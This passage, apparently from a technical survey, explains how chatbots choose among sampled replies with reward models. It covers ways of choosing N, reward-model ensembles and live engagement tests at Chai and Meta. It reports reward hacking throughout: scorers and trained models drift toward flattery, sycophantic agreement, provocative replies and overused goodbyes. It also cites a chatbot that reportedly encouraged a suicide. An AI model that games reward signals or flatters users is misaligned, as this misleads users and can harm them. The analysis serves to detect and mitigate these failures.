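The predictions come from a separate model that estimates how users would rate a reply. V is the predicted rating of best-of-N's choice, which the weights above give for the pool of M + 1 replies. The second term corrects V using the one rating that exists. The factor w is how many times more often best-of-N would send the logged reply than ordinary sampling would. If L of the M extra replies score below the logged one, and no scores tie,

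w = N × C(L, N − 1) / C(M, N − 1)

Suppose the logged reply outscores 12 of 15 extra replies. For best-of-4, w is then 4 × 220/455, or 1.93. Suppose also that V is 0.7, the predicted rating was 0.6, and the user gave a thumbs-up, which counts as 1. The estimate is 0.7 + 1.93 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.47. This is higher than any real rating can be, but only the average over thousands of conversations matters. That average is correct even with a poor prediction model, because the corrections cancel the model's errors on average. Better predictions make the estimate less noisy.

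Large values of N are hard to assess this way. With 15 extra replies, the correction w for best-of-16 is 16 if the logged reply scored higher than all of them and zero otherwise. In the paper's tests, 3,973 rated replies gave only about as much information on best-of-256 as 25 equally weighted ones would have.

The simplest way to choose N, the number of candidates, is to take the value with the highest estimated improvement over ordinary sampling. A safer rule first subtracts from each estimate a margin of error wide enough to cover all the values of N at once, then takes the N with the highest result. If no result is above zero, the chatbot uses ordinary sampling.

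Schweisthal and colleagues tested both rules on school maths problems, with 512 stored answers per problem. The table gives how much each rule changed accuracy compared with ordinary sampling, in percentage points. OASST is a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model from 2023, and Skywork is a newer one.

| Scorer | Model that wrote the answers | Best-of-256 | N with the highest estimate | Safer rule |
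|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| OASST | Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST | Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork | Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
| Skywork | Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

With OASST, the average score kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. Gemma's accuracy was at least 4.84 points above ordinary sampling at some N below 256, but only 4.23 points above at 256. For Qwen, accuracy was highest with no selection, but choosing the N with the highest estimate still led to a harmful N in 73% of trials. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, for the same reason that the replies best-of-N selects tend to be overrated.

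The safer rule reduced the harmful choices to 14%. Its margin was meant to keep them to about 5% but was too narrow at large N. The rule also lost between 0.9 and 3.1 points when the scorer was good and N could safely have been 256. Replacing the OASST scorer with Skywork helped every model far more than any choice of N.

Chat would be a harder test because thumbs-up ratings are noisier than labels that mark answers right or wrong, and the users who rate replies may not be typical.

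### Combining several reward models

If a scorer's errors come partly from chance, a second scorer trained with different random settings should make different ones. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) trained five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. They combined the scores for each reply by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance.

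The table uses three invented scorers and λ = 0.5 to compare replies C and D from the driving-test example.

| Reply | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1.9, 1.8, 2.0 | 1.90 | 1.8 | 1.90 |
| D, if the scorers disagree | 2.3, 3.2, 1.1 | 2.20 | 1.1 | 1.83 |
| D, if they share a bias | 2.3, 2.4, 2.2 | 2.30 | 2.2 | 2.30 |

When the scorers disagree about reply D, averaging their scores still selects it because one scorer overrates it so much. Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance selects C instead. Taking the minimum works if at least one scorer doesn't overrate the reply. But if all three overrate gushing replies, every rule selects D.

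Taking the minimum score across different reward models requires a common zero point. If one model's scores were all five points lower than the others', it would supply the minimum every time. Subtracting each model's average score over the candidate pool fixes this.

Coste and colleagues' chatbot had 1.4 billion parameters and answered written instructions, many of them open-ended. They judged its answers with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. When they flipped 25% of the training labels, best-of-N with either a single scorer or the mean eventually got worse as N grew. They saw no decline with the minimum or the variance penalty. At the largest N, the ensembles' gold reward was about 75% higher than a single scorer's with flipped labels, and about 30% higher without. However, the largest N was 12,500, and with that many candidates a single scorer is more likely to pick a bad reply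 that it scored too highly. A live chatbot with 16 candidates would gain much less from an ensemble.

Four extra scorers would also raise the cost of the hypothetical chat turn used earlier, from $220 to $540 per million turns for best-of-4 and from $520 to $1,080 for best-of-16. If the scorers shared layers, as Sparrow's did, they would cost less, but their errors would probably be more alike.

How alike they are determines what an ensemble can achieve. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyse a simple case with two possible answers and m equally good scorers whose margins are normally distributed, with correlation η between any two. Together they are worth

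m / ( 1 + η × (m − 1) )

independent scorers. Suppose one scorer picks the right answer 70% of the time. Five independent ones would be right 88% of the time, but five with a correlation of 0.5 only 75%. Adding more could never raise that above 77%.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that, on chat-like tasks, ensembles whose members came from separately pretrained language models did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the random settings of the final training stage, like those of Coste and colleagues. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member. If the people who supplied the comparisons liked flattery, for instance, every scorer trained on their choices would learn to score it highly.

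### Tuning N or the selection temperature

HedgeTune, from Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, leaves the scorer alone and looks for the point where stronger selection stops helping. It needs a sample of replies with both proxy and true rewards. It converts each proxy reward to a rank u between 0 and 1, and treats true reward as a function t(u) of rank. The average true reward under best-of-N is then the integral of t(u) × N × u^(N−1), and the peak is where its derivative with respect to N is zero:

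integral from 0 to 1 of t(u) × (1 + N × ln u) × u^(N−1) = 0

In an invented example, a reply whose reward-model score ranks at u, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), has quality t(u) = u − 0.5u¹⁰. Quality rises with rank up to about the 84th percentile, then falls, so that the top-ranked reply is about as good as the median one. The average quality of the reply chosen by best-of-N is N/(N + 1) − 0.5N/(N + 10), which peaks at N = 6.

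| N | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 6 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.55 |

The same method can set the temperature in soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but favours high scores. The best temperature is the one at which rank and true reward are no longer correlated among the replies the system sends. Favouring high ranks more strongly than this does not improve the replies.

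Khalaf and colleagues also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-N with that many candidates. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the result stays within 0.007 nats of the ideal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Because μ doesn't have to be a whole number, developers can adjust the strength of selection more finely than with N. But the method offers little extra protection against exploitation of the scorer, because with the same average number of candidates, it makes the top-ranked reply more likely by the same factor as best-of-N does. With μ = 3, about 5% of users would also get a reply with no selection at all.

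The researchers repeated Coste and colleagues' set-up with 44-million-parameter scorers and 12,600 replies to each instruction. When the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak for all three selection methods. The best setting was no selection when the scorer's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout. The instructions were open-ended, but a model again judged the replies.

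Tuning N assumes only that the calibration sample resembles live conversations. It doesn't correct the scorer's errors, so the result can't be better than the highest point on the curve. It also uses the same N for every message, including those where selection favours sycophancy from the start. A bias shared by several scorers makes no difference if people supply the true rewards, but if another model with the same bias supplies them, HedgeTune will recommend too large an N.

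### Limiting how much a high score can count

Huang and colleagues' cautious alternative to best-of-N, inference-time pessimism, limits how far a high score can raise a reply's probability, however large N is. It multiplies the probability of each reply by

max( 0, (r − c) / β )

where r is the reply's reward and c is a cut-off. The constant β sets the degree of caution. The procedure is:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
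2. Find the c at which the multipliers average 1 over the pool.
3. Go through the candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and send the first one accepted.
4. If none passes, send a fresh draw. In the experiments, the researchers sent the best-of-N winner instead.

With β = 0.5, the cut-off for the driving-test pool is 1.23. Reply A scores below it and is never chosen, while B, C and D have chances of 13%, 33% and 53%. Soft best-of-N at a temperature of 0.5 gives D a 59% chance. The difference is larger for extreme scores, because the weight a reply receives grows exponentially with its score in soft best-of-N but only linearly in this method.

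The theory behind the method assumes that the scorer's squared error is small on average over ordinary replies, but allows large errors on rare ones. Because the theory measures squared error, it needs scores on a meaningful scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee. The best β depends on the size of the error, so developers have to find it by testing.

Most of the evidence comes from maths and multiple-choice questions, with 8,192 candidates. When Mistral-7B answered school maths problems and OASST scored them, best-of-N was 12% less accurate than ordinary sampling, in relative terms, and pessimism was 4% more accurate. With ArmoRM, a much better scorer, best-of-N raised accuracy by 64% and pessimism by 53%. Huang and colleagues tuned β in these tests but kept N fixed, and they found that best-of-N did about as well as pessimism once they tuned N too. A small test on 128 open-ended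 requests from AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, was too noisy to show which method was better.

Pessimism needs no extra model, so it adds little computation beyond generating the candidates. It does not correct common scoring errors. If the scorer overrates agreement in half of all replies, those replies are not rare, so the rule will favour them.

### Penalising unfamiliar replies

Yu and colleagues assume that a reward model is most often wrong about replies unlike those it usually sees. To detect such replies, they take the list of numbers that an inner layer of the reward model produces for each reply and train a small second network to predict it. The second network learns only from ordinary replies by the chatbot, so it should predict badly when a reply is unusual. The final score is

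reward − λ × (squared prediction error)

after both quantities have been put on the same scale. Training needs prompts but no human labels. At selection time, the penalty costs roughly as much as a second scorer, or about $80 more per million turns for best-of-4 in the invented example.

The table shows accuracy with OASST as the scorer and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model writing up to 512 answers. The second network learned only from the school maths problems.

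| Selection by | School maths: peak | N = 512 | Harder maths: peak | N = 512 | Varied reasoning: peak | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty clearly limited the decline. But the OASST reward model was so unreliable on the two harder sets that ignoring its scores and using the penalty alone, which picks the most familiar answer, worked best.

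In the laundry problem, the penalty moved the wrong answer from first place to 996th out of 1,000. Yu and colleagues think this was probably because the final answer wasn't in the required format, so the penalty might have left the same mistake near the top if the format had been right.

They expect the method to carry over to safety and alignment tasks but tested it only on questions with definite answers. In chat, a penalty on unfamiliar replies could remove good ones, such as a joke or an unusual suggestion. It could also fail to correct the most common biases, such as a preference for flattery, because flattery is familiar.

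### Learning how much to trust each scorer

An ensemble can weight its members by how well they have done instead of treating them equally. Wang and colleagues call their version a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. Each candidate gets the score

(a − 1) × ln p(y) + w₁ × s₁(y) + w₂ × s₂(y) + …

where p(y) is its probability under the reference model and s₁, s₂ and so on are the scorers' values. The first term is the fluency penalty from earlier, with a − 1 as its weight.

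A program fits the weights on a calibration set in which the true reward of every candidate is known, adjusting them step by step to raise the average true reward of the replies the system would send. A scorer's weight can be negative, because if the scorer is wrong more often than chance, a high score from it is a reason to reject a reply.

In the main test, four small language models scored one another's answers to school maths problems, using average log-probability per token. The researchers fitted the weights on 200 problems. The table shows accuracy on the remaining problems, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers.

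| Model that wrote the answers | Ordinary sampling | Best unweighted selection | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Fitted weights beat the best unweighted method by one to three points for three of the models and made no difference for the strongest model. The other test used multiple-choice questions about images, so neither test involved conversation.

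Fitted weights can sometimes remove a bias that every scorer has, which the mean, minimum and variance penalty cannot do. Suppose one scorer's value is quality plus length, and another's is quality plus three times length. Three times the first minus the second leaves twice the quality and no length. This works only if the scorers have the bias in different proportions and the calibration ratings don't have it. For chat, those ratings have to come from people, which is expensive, and weights fitted to a small calibration set can easily overfit.

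### A procedure for one reward model and a small labelling budget

A team with one reward model and a budget of about 500 human judgements can't afford to rate whole pools, but it can compare a few values of N directly:

1. Draw 16 replies to each of 400 recent conversations and score them. In each pool, mark the first reply drawn, the best of the first four and the best of all 16. Set 100 conversations aside.
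2. Before paying for any judgements, compare the three sets of replies for length, formatting, questions and expressions of doubt. Read the 50 highest-scoring winners and correct any obvious fault.
3. In the remaining 300 conversations, ask people to choose between the first reply and the best of four, then between the best of four and the best of 16. Hide which is which. In about a quarter of cases the two replies are the same, so count those as ties. This takes about 450 judgements and gives a margin of error of about five percentage points on each win rate.
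4. Use best-of-4 if it clearly beats the first reply, and best-of-16 only if that clearly beats best-of-4. If neither does, send ordinary replies and improve the scorer.
5. Compare the chosen setting with ordinary replies in the 100 conversations set aside, which takes about 75 more judgements. The margin is then eight or nine points, enough to catch only a serious mistake, but these judgements had no influence on the choice of N.

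If best-of-16 loses to best-of-4, the team can use the losing replies to decide what to try next. If the replies are odd in many different ways, the scorer's errors are probably partly random. The best-supported remedy is then to train more scorers on the existing comparisons and subtract the variance of their scores from the mean, which needs no new labels. Starting the scorers from different language models is better, if the team can afford it.

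When the losing replies keep showing the same fault, such as agreeing with the user, an ensemble will probably score that fault highly too. The team should instead collect comparisons between replies that differ mainly in that fault, or train a separate classifier to detect it and reject candidates whose classifier score is above a threshold. There is too little evidence from chat to make pessimism or the penalty on unfamiliar replies a first choice.

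The result applies only to the chatbot, sampling settings and scorer that the team tested, so changing any of them requires a new check. Later checks can be cheaper because, once a few thousand users have rated ordinary replies, the team can use Schweisthal and colleagues' estimator to compare many values of N without paying for more judgements.

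## Testing ranked replies on real users

Raters can say which of two replies is better, but they don't have to wait for the reply or continue the conversation afterwards. An A/B test measures the effect on users who do both. It randomly assigns users to two versions of a chatbot, so any difference in their behaviour too large to be chance must come from differences between the versions.

### How Chai tested best-of-4

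The main published live test of best-of-N in chat comes from Chai, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes a series of A/B tests on the app. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. Most tests used best-of-4 and scored the replies with a version of GPT-2 about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size.

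The team collected no comparisons from paid raters. It took labels from a log of 50 million replies and trained scorers to predict them:

- **Continuation:** a reply is good if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K = 1, any answer from the user is enough.
- **Retry:** a reply is good unless the user presses the button that asks for a different one.
- **Stars:** a reply is good if the user gives it enough stars out of four. The app asked for ratings on 5% of replies.

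The team first tested each new scorer by randomly assigning users to ordinary replies or to best-of-4 and comparing mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. This test lasted 12 hours, or longer if a group had fewer than 20,000 sessions. A scorer that beat the previous best went on to a second test with at least 10,000 new users in each group. The second test measured retention, the share of users still chatting 30 days after their first conversation. The paper gives only relative changes. If 10% of users normally came back, a 30% increase would mean that 13% did.

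### What made conversations longer

More training data helped most. Each tenfold increase in the number of logged replies added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which reached about 50% with 24 million replies. About 14 of those points came from giving the scorer the last 256 tokens of the conversation instead of the last three exchanges. Making the scorer ten times larger added only five points.

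The choice of label also affected conversation length. With 12 million replies, the continuation label lengthened conversations by 51% and the retry label by 21%. Star ratings did worse, partly because users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 10%, while one that predicted whether it would get four lengthened them by 1%, which is within the margin of error. Given this difference, avoiding poor replies seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones.

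Larger pools lengthened conversations further, by 6.9% with eight candidates and 13.6% with 16, compared with four. The team also delayed replies to measure the effect of waiting. One extra second shortened conversations by 3.0%, and two seconds by 6.1%. Irvine and colleagues kept the pool at four candidates as a compromise between quality, computing cost and delay.

The delay figures alone don't rule out a larger pool. If each second of delay shortens conversations by about 3%, 16 candidates would have to add four and a half seconds to cancel their benefit. In the invented chat turn used earlier, going from four candidates to 16 adds 0.2 seconds, which would shorten conversations by about 0.6%. Unless Chai's servers were already full, computing cost was probably the main reason to stop at four.

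### The longest conversations did not bring back the most users

The most useful of Chai's tests ran for 30 days and compared three scorers with ordinary replies. Each scorer learned from a different label.

| What the scorer predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
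| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation label produced the longest conversations but less than half the retention gain of the combined label. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the difference between the retry label and the combined label could be.

Chai's own screening rule would have kept the retry-label scorer out of the retention test. The rule admitted only scorers that set a new record for conversation length, and the retry label's gain of 3.6% fell short. A developer who runs only short tests could easily discard the scorer that users prefer in the long run.

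Irvine and colleagues don't explain the result. Fewer retries can't be the whole explanation, because all three scorers reduced retries by about the same amount. It may be partly that people continue for many reasons, including to correct the chatbot or argue with it, whereas a retry is a complaint about one reply.

The exact numbers call for caution because the company tested its own product and the paper still has "X%" in place of some results. Gains also varied between tests. A small GPT-2 scorer trained on the combined label lengthened conversations by 17% in the 30-day test, but by 28% and 37% in two others. The team warns against comparing tests from different times because the users and the app kept changing. GPT-J was also a weak chatbot by current standards. A current model writes fewer poor replies, so selection would probably improve its replies less.

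### Signals that reward provocation

Users don't necessarily enjoy longer conversations more. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) examined how the choice of user signal affects the kinds of reply that get picked. They used 3.1 million replies from the public deployment of BlenderBot, a 3-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta. For each signal, they trained a classifier, sampled 20 candidate replies and picked the one with the highest predicted probability of that signal.

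This study had five crowd workers compare each chosen reply with BlenderBot's usual one instead of running an A/B test. GPT-3.5 labelled the replies for unwanted behaviour, and its labels matched the researchers' own more than 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost.

| Signal used for ranking | Lead over usual reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Asks for information |
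|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual reply) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Probability under the chatbot | +3.0 | 16.0% | 7.0% | 43.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| User answers with 20 or more words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Answer has 5 or more words and isn't negative | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
| Answer has 5 or more words and is joyful | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

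"User answers at all" is Chai's continuation label with K = 1. In this experiment, ranking by that label made replies more controversial, and judges liked them no better than the usual ones. Pang and colleagues suggest that the classifier may favour replies that provoke the user into answering once more. Ranking by joyful answers halved the share of controversial replies, and judges still preferred the resulting replies to the usual ones by a significant margin.

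Pang and colleagues point out that avoiding controversy could prevent serious conversations about injustice or bad news. Joy is also an imperfect signal, since someone who has just failed a driving test may not answer joyfully even to an excellent reply. Most of the signals also made the chatbot ask more questions, sometimes irrelevant ones.

The researchers also tried to predict how many more messages the user would send in the conversation, but they couldn't train a useful classifier because one reply has too little influence on what happens ten messages later. For the same reason, training a scorer directly on 30-day retention probably wouldn't solve the problem in Chai's results.

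### What Meta learned from user reactions

Two later studies from Meta tested user signals on a much larger scale. Both used selection to train the chatbot, not to choose each live reply, so they don't measure the benefit of best-of-N. But they show what happens when a system optimises such signals.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI assistant would give a reply a heart, or "love", reaction. Users give one to about one message in 1,000. The researchers chose this signal partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the product may give more hearts.

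During training, the system repeatedly sampled four replies, picked the best and updated the model towards it. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The researchers then compared three versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
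| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, not the live users. The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. The researchers treated every prompt as independent in their significance tests, although they assigned users to versions and one user can send many prompts. The uncertainty is therefore larger than they report, and the 9.7% increase, which was only just significant, may not be reliable.

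People often give a heart to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" in them were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. One reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The continuation label would have penalised that reply, but it rewards anything that keeps the user typing.

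The second study, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied the main preference data. The team also trained models to predict five user signals but kept only two of them, whether the user continues within ten minutes and whether the user gives a thumbs-up. It used these two only as extra scores for choosing training examples, and not as rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

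- Users often ignore a clarifying question and give the thumbs-up to the final answer, so the scorer prefers long answers to questions.
- Many thumbs-ups come at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common, so the scorer learns to like flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative signals differs between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a scorer can predict well by recognising the activity.
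- The scorer pays too much attention to the user's mood in earlier messages and too little to the latest reply.

The last two problems matter less for best-of-N. All the candidates answer the same conversation, so anything that depends only on the activity or on earlier messages shifts every score equally. It can make the scorer worse at telling replies apart, but it can't directly favour one candidate. The first two problems still apply fully, because candidates can differ in whether they ask a question or flatter the user.

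Meta tested each new version on about 10% of traffic for seven days. It measured engagement breadth (the average share of days on which a user was active) and engagement depth (the average amount of activity among users who were active at all). Seven of the eight versions released after launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Depth can mislead because it leaves out inactive users. If many inactive users try a better chatbot for one short conversation, average depth can fall even though nobody is chatting less.

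Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user traffic scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning of overoptimisation.

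The 65% limit can't be applied to best-of-N, because the best of four replies beats a fresh sample 80% of the time by arithmetic alone when the reward model that picked it does the scoring. The second warning can still be used, so if a reward model trained on different data prefers the selected replies less than half the time, the developers should find out why before showing them to users.

### When good replies make a bad conversation

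A reward model usually scores one reply given the conversation so far, but a user experiences the whole conversation. For example, a question at the end of a reply can show interest, but if every reply ends with one, the conversation feels like an interrogation, even though each reply would rank above the other candidates.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) report that this happened when they trained a counselling chatbot on a reward model of psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. A single reply that opens this way is harmless, so a scorer that rates each reply separately is unlikely to penalise it.

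Selection can also reinforce a habit within a conversation, because the chosen reply becomes part of the text that the chatbot continues. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from their reward model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, which the researchers attribute to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages. In best-of-N, a reward model that slightly favors emojis could start the same process by selecting a reply that contains one early in the conversation.

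Giving the reward model the chatbot's own earlier replies may not be enough. Baldo and colleagues also trained their chatbot on conversations with a simulated patient, with up to four chatbot replies each, and used the average score as the reward. The reward model's input now included the repetition. Its scores kept rising, but results on a separate benchmark of counselling conversations improved at first and then declined, as they had when the team trained on single replies. Adding 15,000 comparisons that targeted the known faults didn't help for long either, because the chatbot learned to exploit mostly different ones. Best-of-N selects less strongly than long reinforcement learning, so these faults should develop more slowly, but the reward model still misses the same problems.

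One cause is the training data. *MUSIC* (2025) notes that most public preference data compare single replies, or conversations that differ only in the last reply. The paper adds pairs of conversations that differ in quality throughout. A reward model trained with these pairs agreed more often with Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of whole conversations and did no worse on single replies.

Feedback on whole conversations can also correct the balance between criteria. *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) simulated five-message chats in which one language model played the user and another rated the user's satisfaction at the end. Optimising each reply separately could make the conversation worse, because some replies were acceptable on their own but led to harm later. The best results came from using the final rating to learn how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness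 for each type of user. Because language models played all the parts, the experiment is better evidence that the problem exists than of the size of the benefit.

### Scoring a reply by where it leads

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, calculate what a reply contributes to the rest of the conversation. A language model plays the user and continues the conversation several times from the candidate reply, and the candidate's score is

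average, over the simulated continuations, of the reward for the whole conversation

The reward for a conversation is

task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score for interactivity

where λ sets the cost of each token that the user has to read or write. The token term is the opposite of Chai's continuation label. If two conversations solve the same problem equally well, the shorter one scores higher.

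In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. Reply A provides the program immediately, based on several guesses about what the user wants. Reply B first asks the user about those points. A language model that judged only the immediate reply preferred A, which looked more complete. Simulating two or three more exchanges reversed the ranking, because A's guesses turned out to be wrong and B's questions led to a correct program.

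Wu and colleagues used these scores to train Llama-3.1-8B, then asked 201 paid participants to write a document with either the original or a trained version. Training increased participants' satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. Instructing the original model to ask questions worked less well, and one participant complained that it asked the same ones "over and over". Writing a document has a clear end, so these results may not apply to people who chat for company.

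Simulating the rest of a conversation is too slow for ranking live replies. Suppose a system simulates three continuations of each of four candidates, and each continuation has two more exchanges of 50-token messages. The system has to generate 2,400 extra tokens, compared with 200 for the candidates themselves. It must also write the four messages in a continuation one after another, which adds about four seconds at 50 tokens a second. It would be more practical to run the simulations in advance on logged conversations and train an ordinary reward model to predict the results. The live system would then be as fast as any other best-of-N system, but its scores would be only as realistic as the simulated users.

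### Whether engagement is a good goal

Developers of social chatbots have a reasonable case for measuring engagement. Irvine and colleagues argue that people use these products for entertainment, so whether they keep chatting and come back is direct evidence of success. Paid raters are expensive and may not share users' tastes. Han and colleagues similarly argue that annotators who follow written guidelines may not represent the product's users. Nie and colleagues add that social conversation, unlike maths or coding, has no correct answers to check replies against.

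Optimising a chatbot for engagement doesn't have to make it worse in other ways. During Meta's project, the share of replies that violated a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. But Meta relied mainly on annotators' judgements and monitored many other measures, so these results support using engagement as one measure among several, not as the only target.

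High retention does not show that a product is good for its users, because they can return for other reasons. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, examined five popular companion apps and found that all of them used manipulative design to increase spending and engagement. These features were in the interface, not in a reply-ranking system, but they would still raise retention. Average conversation length, like a win rate, also hides rare disasters. Rauh and colleagues cite a press report that a chatbot on Chai encouraged a man to end his life.

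Evidence about long-term well-being is still limited. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively, used them for companionship or confided in them more spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that time spent and frequency of use should not be the main objectives for an AI companion.

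The association was small. Users whose intensity was one standard deviation higher had well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people. The study also can't establish that chatbots caused this difference. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, alongside chatbot use and well-being, so people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to chatbots. Intensity in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second. 63% of the original participants did not return, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for that. Zhang and colleagues also cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness.

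This evidence is too weak to conclude that a more engaging chatbot generally harms its users. Even without proof of harm, developers have reason to reject conversation length as a target, because in Chai's own test it poorly predicted whether users came back. Retention is a better target because it depends on users choosing to return on later days, but it can't distinguish enjoyment from dependence. It is safer to ask users what they thought of the conversation and use engagement to check their answers.

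### A plan for a live test

Suppose a team has found that raters prefer best-of-4 to ordinary replies and wants to know whether users benefit. It should assign new users at random to three groups and keep them there for the whole test:

1. Users in the first group get ordinary replies as usual.
2. For the second group, the system writes and scores four candidates but sends one at random.
3. Users in the third group get the candidate with the highest score.

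The second and third groups wait equally long, so the difference between them is the effect of choosing better replies. The difference between the first and second is the effect of the delay. The launch decision depends on comparing the third group with the first, because that difference includes both effects.

| Measure | Source | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the conversation | One question after a random sample of conversations | Main measure, which must improve |
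| 30-day retention | Logs | Must not fall |
| Retry rate | Logs | Supporting evidence |
| Conversation length | Logs | An increase alone doesn't count as success |
| Dangerous advice and agreement with false claims | Classifier, then human review | Guardrail: stop the test if either clearly rises |
| Goodbyes, questions, emojis and reply length | Automatic counts over whole conversations | Guardrail: read conversations if any changes sharply |
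| Very long daily use | Logs | Guardrail: investigate an increase, even if satisfaction is up |

Users may be satisfied with flattery or a confident wrong answer, so human reviewers should also compare a sample of whole conversations from each group without knowing which group each came from. The team should choose the main measure and set the guardrail limits before the test starts. Otherwise, with this many measures, at least one is likely to look good by chance.

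The number of users needed depends on how small an effect the team wants to detect. If 10% of users normally return after 30 days, the team needs about 15,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 11%, and about 58,000 for a rise to 10.5%. These figures use the usual 5% significance level. For rare harms, the team has to count replies. To detect a doubling from one dangerous reply in 10,000 to two, it needs about 235,000 replies per group, and more if a few users account for most of them.

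The test should start with a small share of traffic for a few days, to catch technical faults and obvious harm. The full test must then run until the last user to join has been in it for 30 days. A week, the length of Meta's tests, is enough to measure reactions and activity but not whether people keep coming back. The team can stop at any time if a guardrail fails, but it shouldn't stop early because the results look good, since repeated checking makes a false positive more likely.

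Effects on well-being take longer to measure. The team could survey each group about well-being and time spent with other people at the start and again after six months or a year. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of Zhang and colleagues' study, because users' existing loneliness would be about the same in every group. But detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations would take about 39,000 respondents per group. With 1,000 per group, the survey could reliably detect only differences of about 0.13 standard deviations or more, so finding no difference would rule out a large harm but not a small one.

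## Ranking every reply or training the model to write the winner

If a live test shows that users prefer ranked replies, the developers can either keep ranking candidates at every turn or train the language model until a single sample resembles the reply that ranking would have picked.

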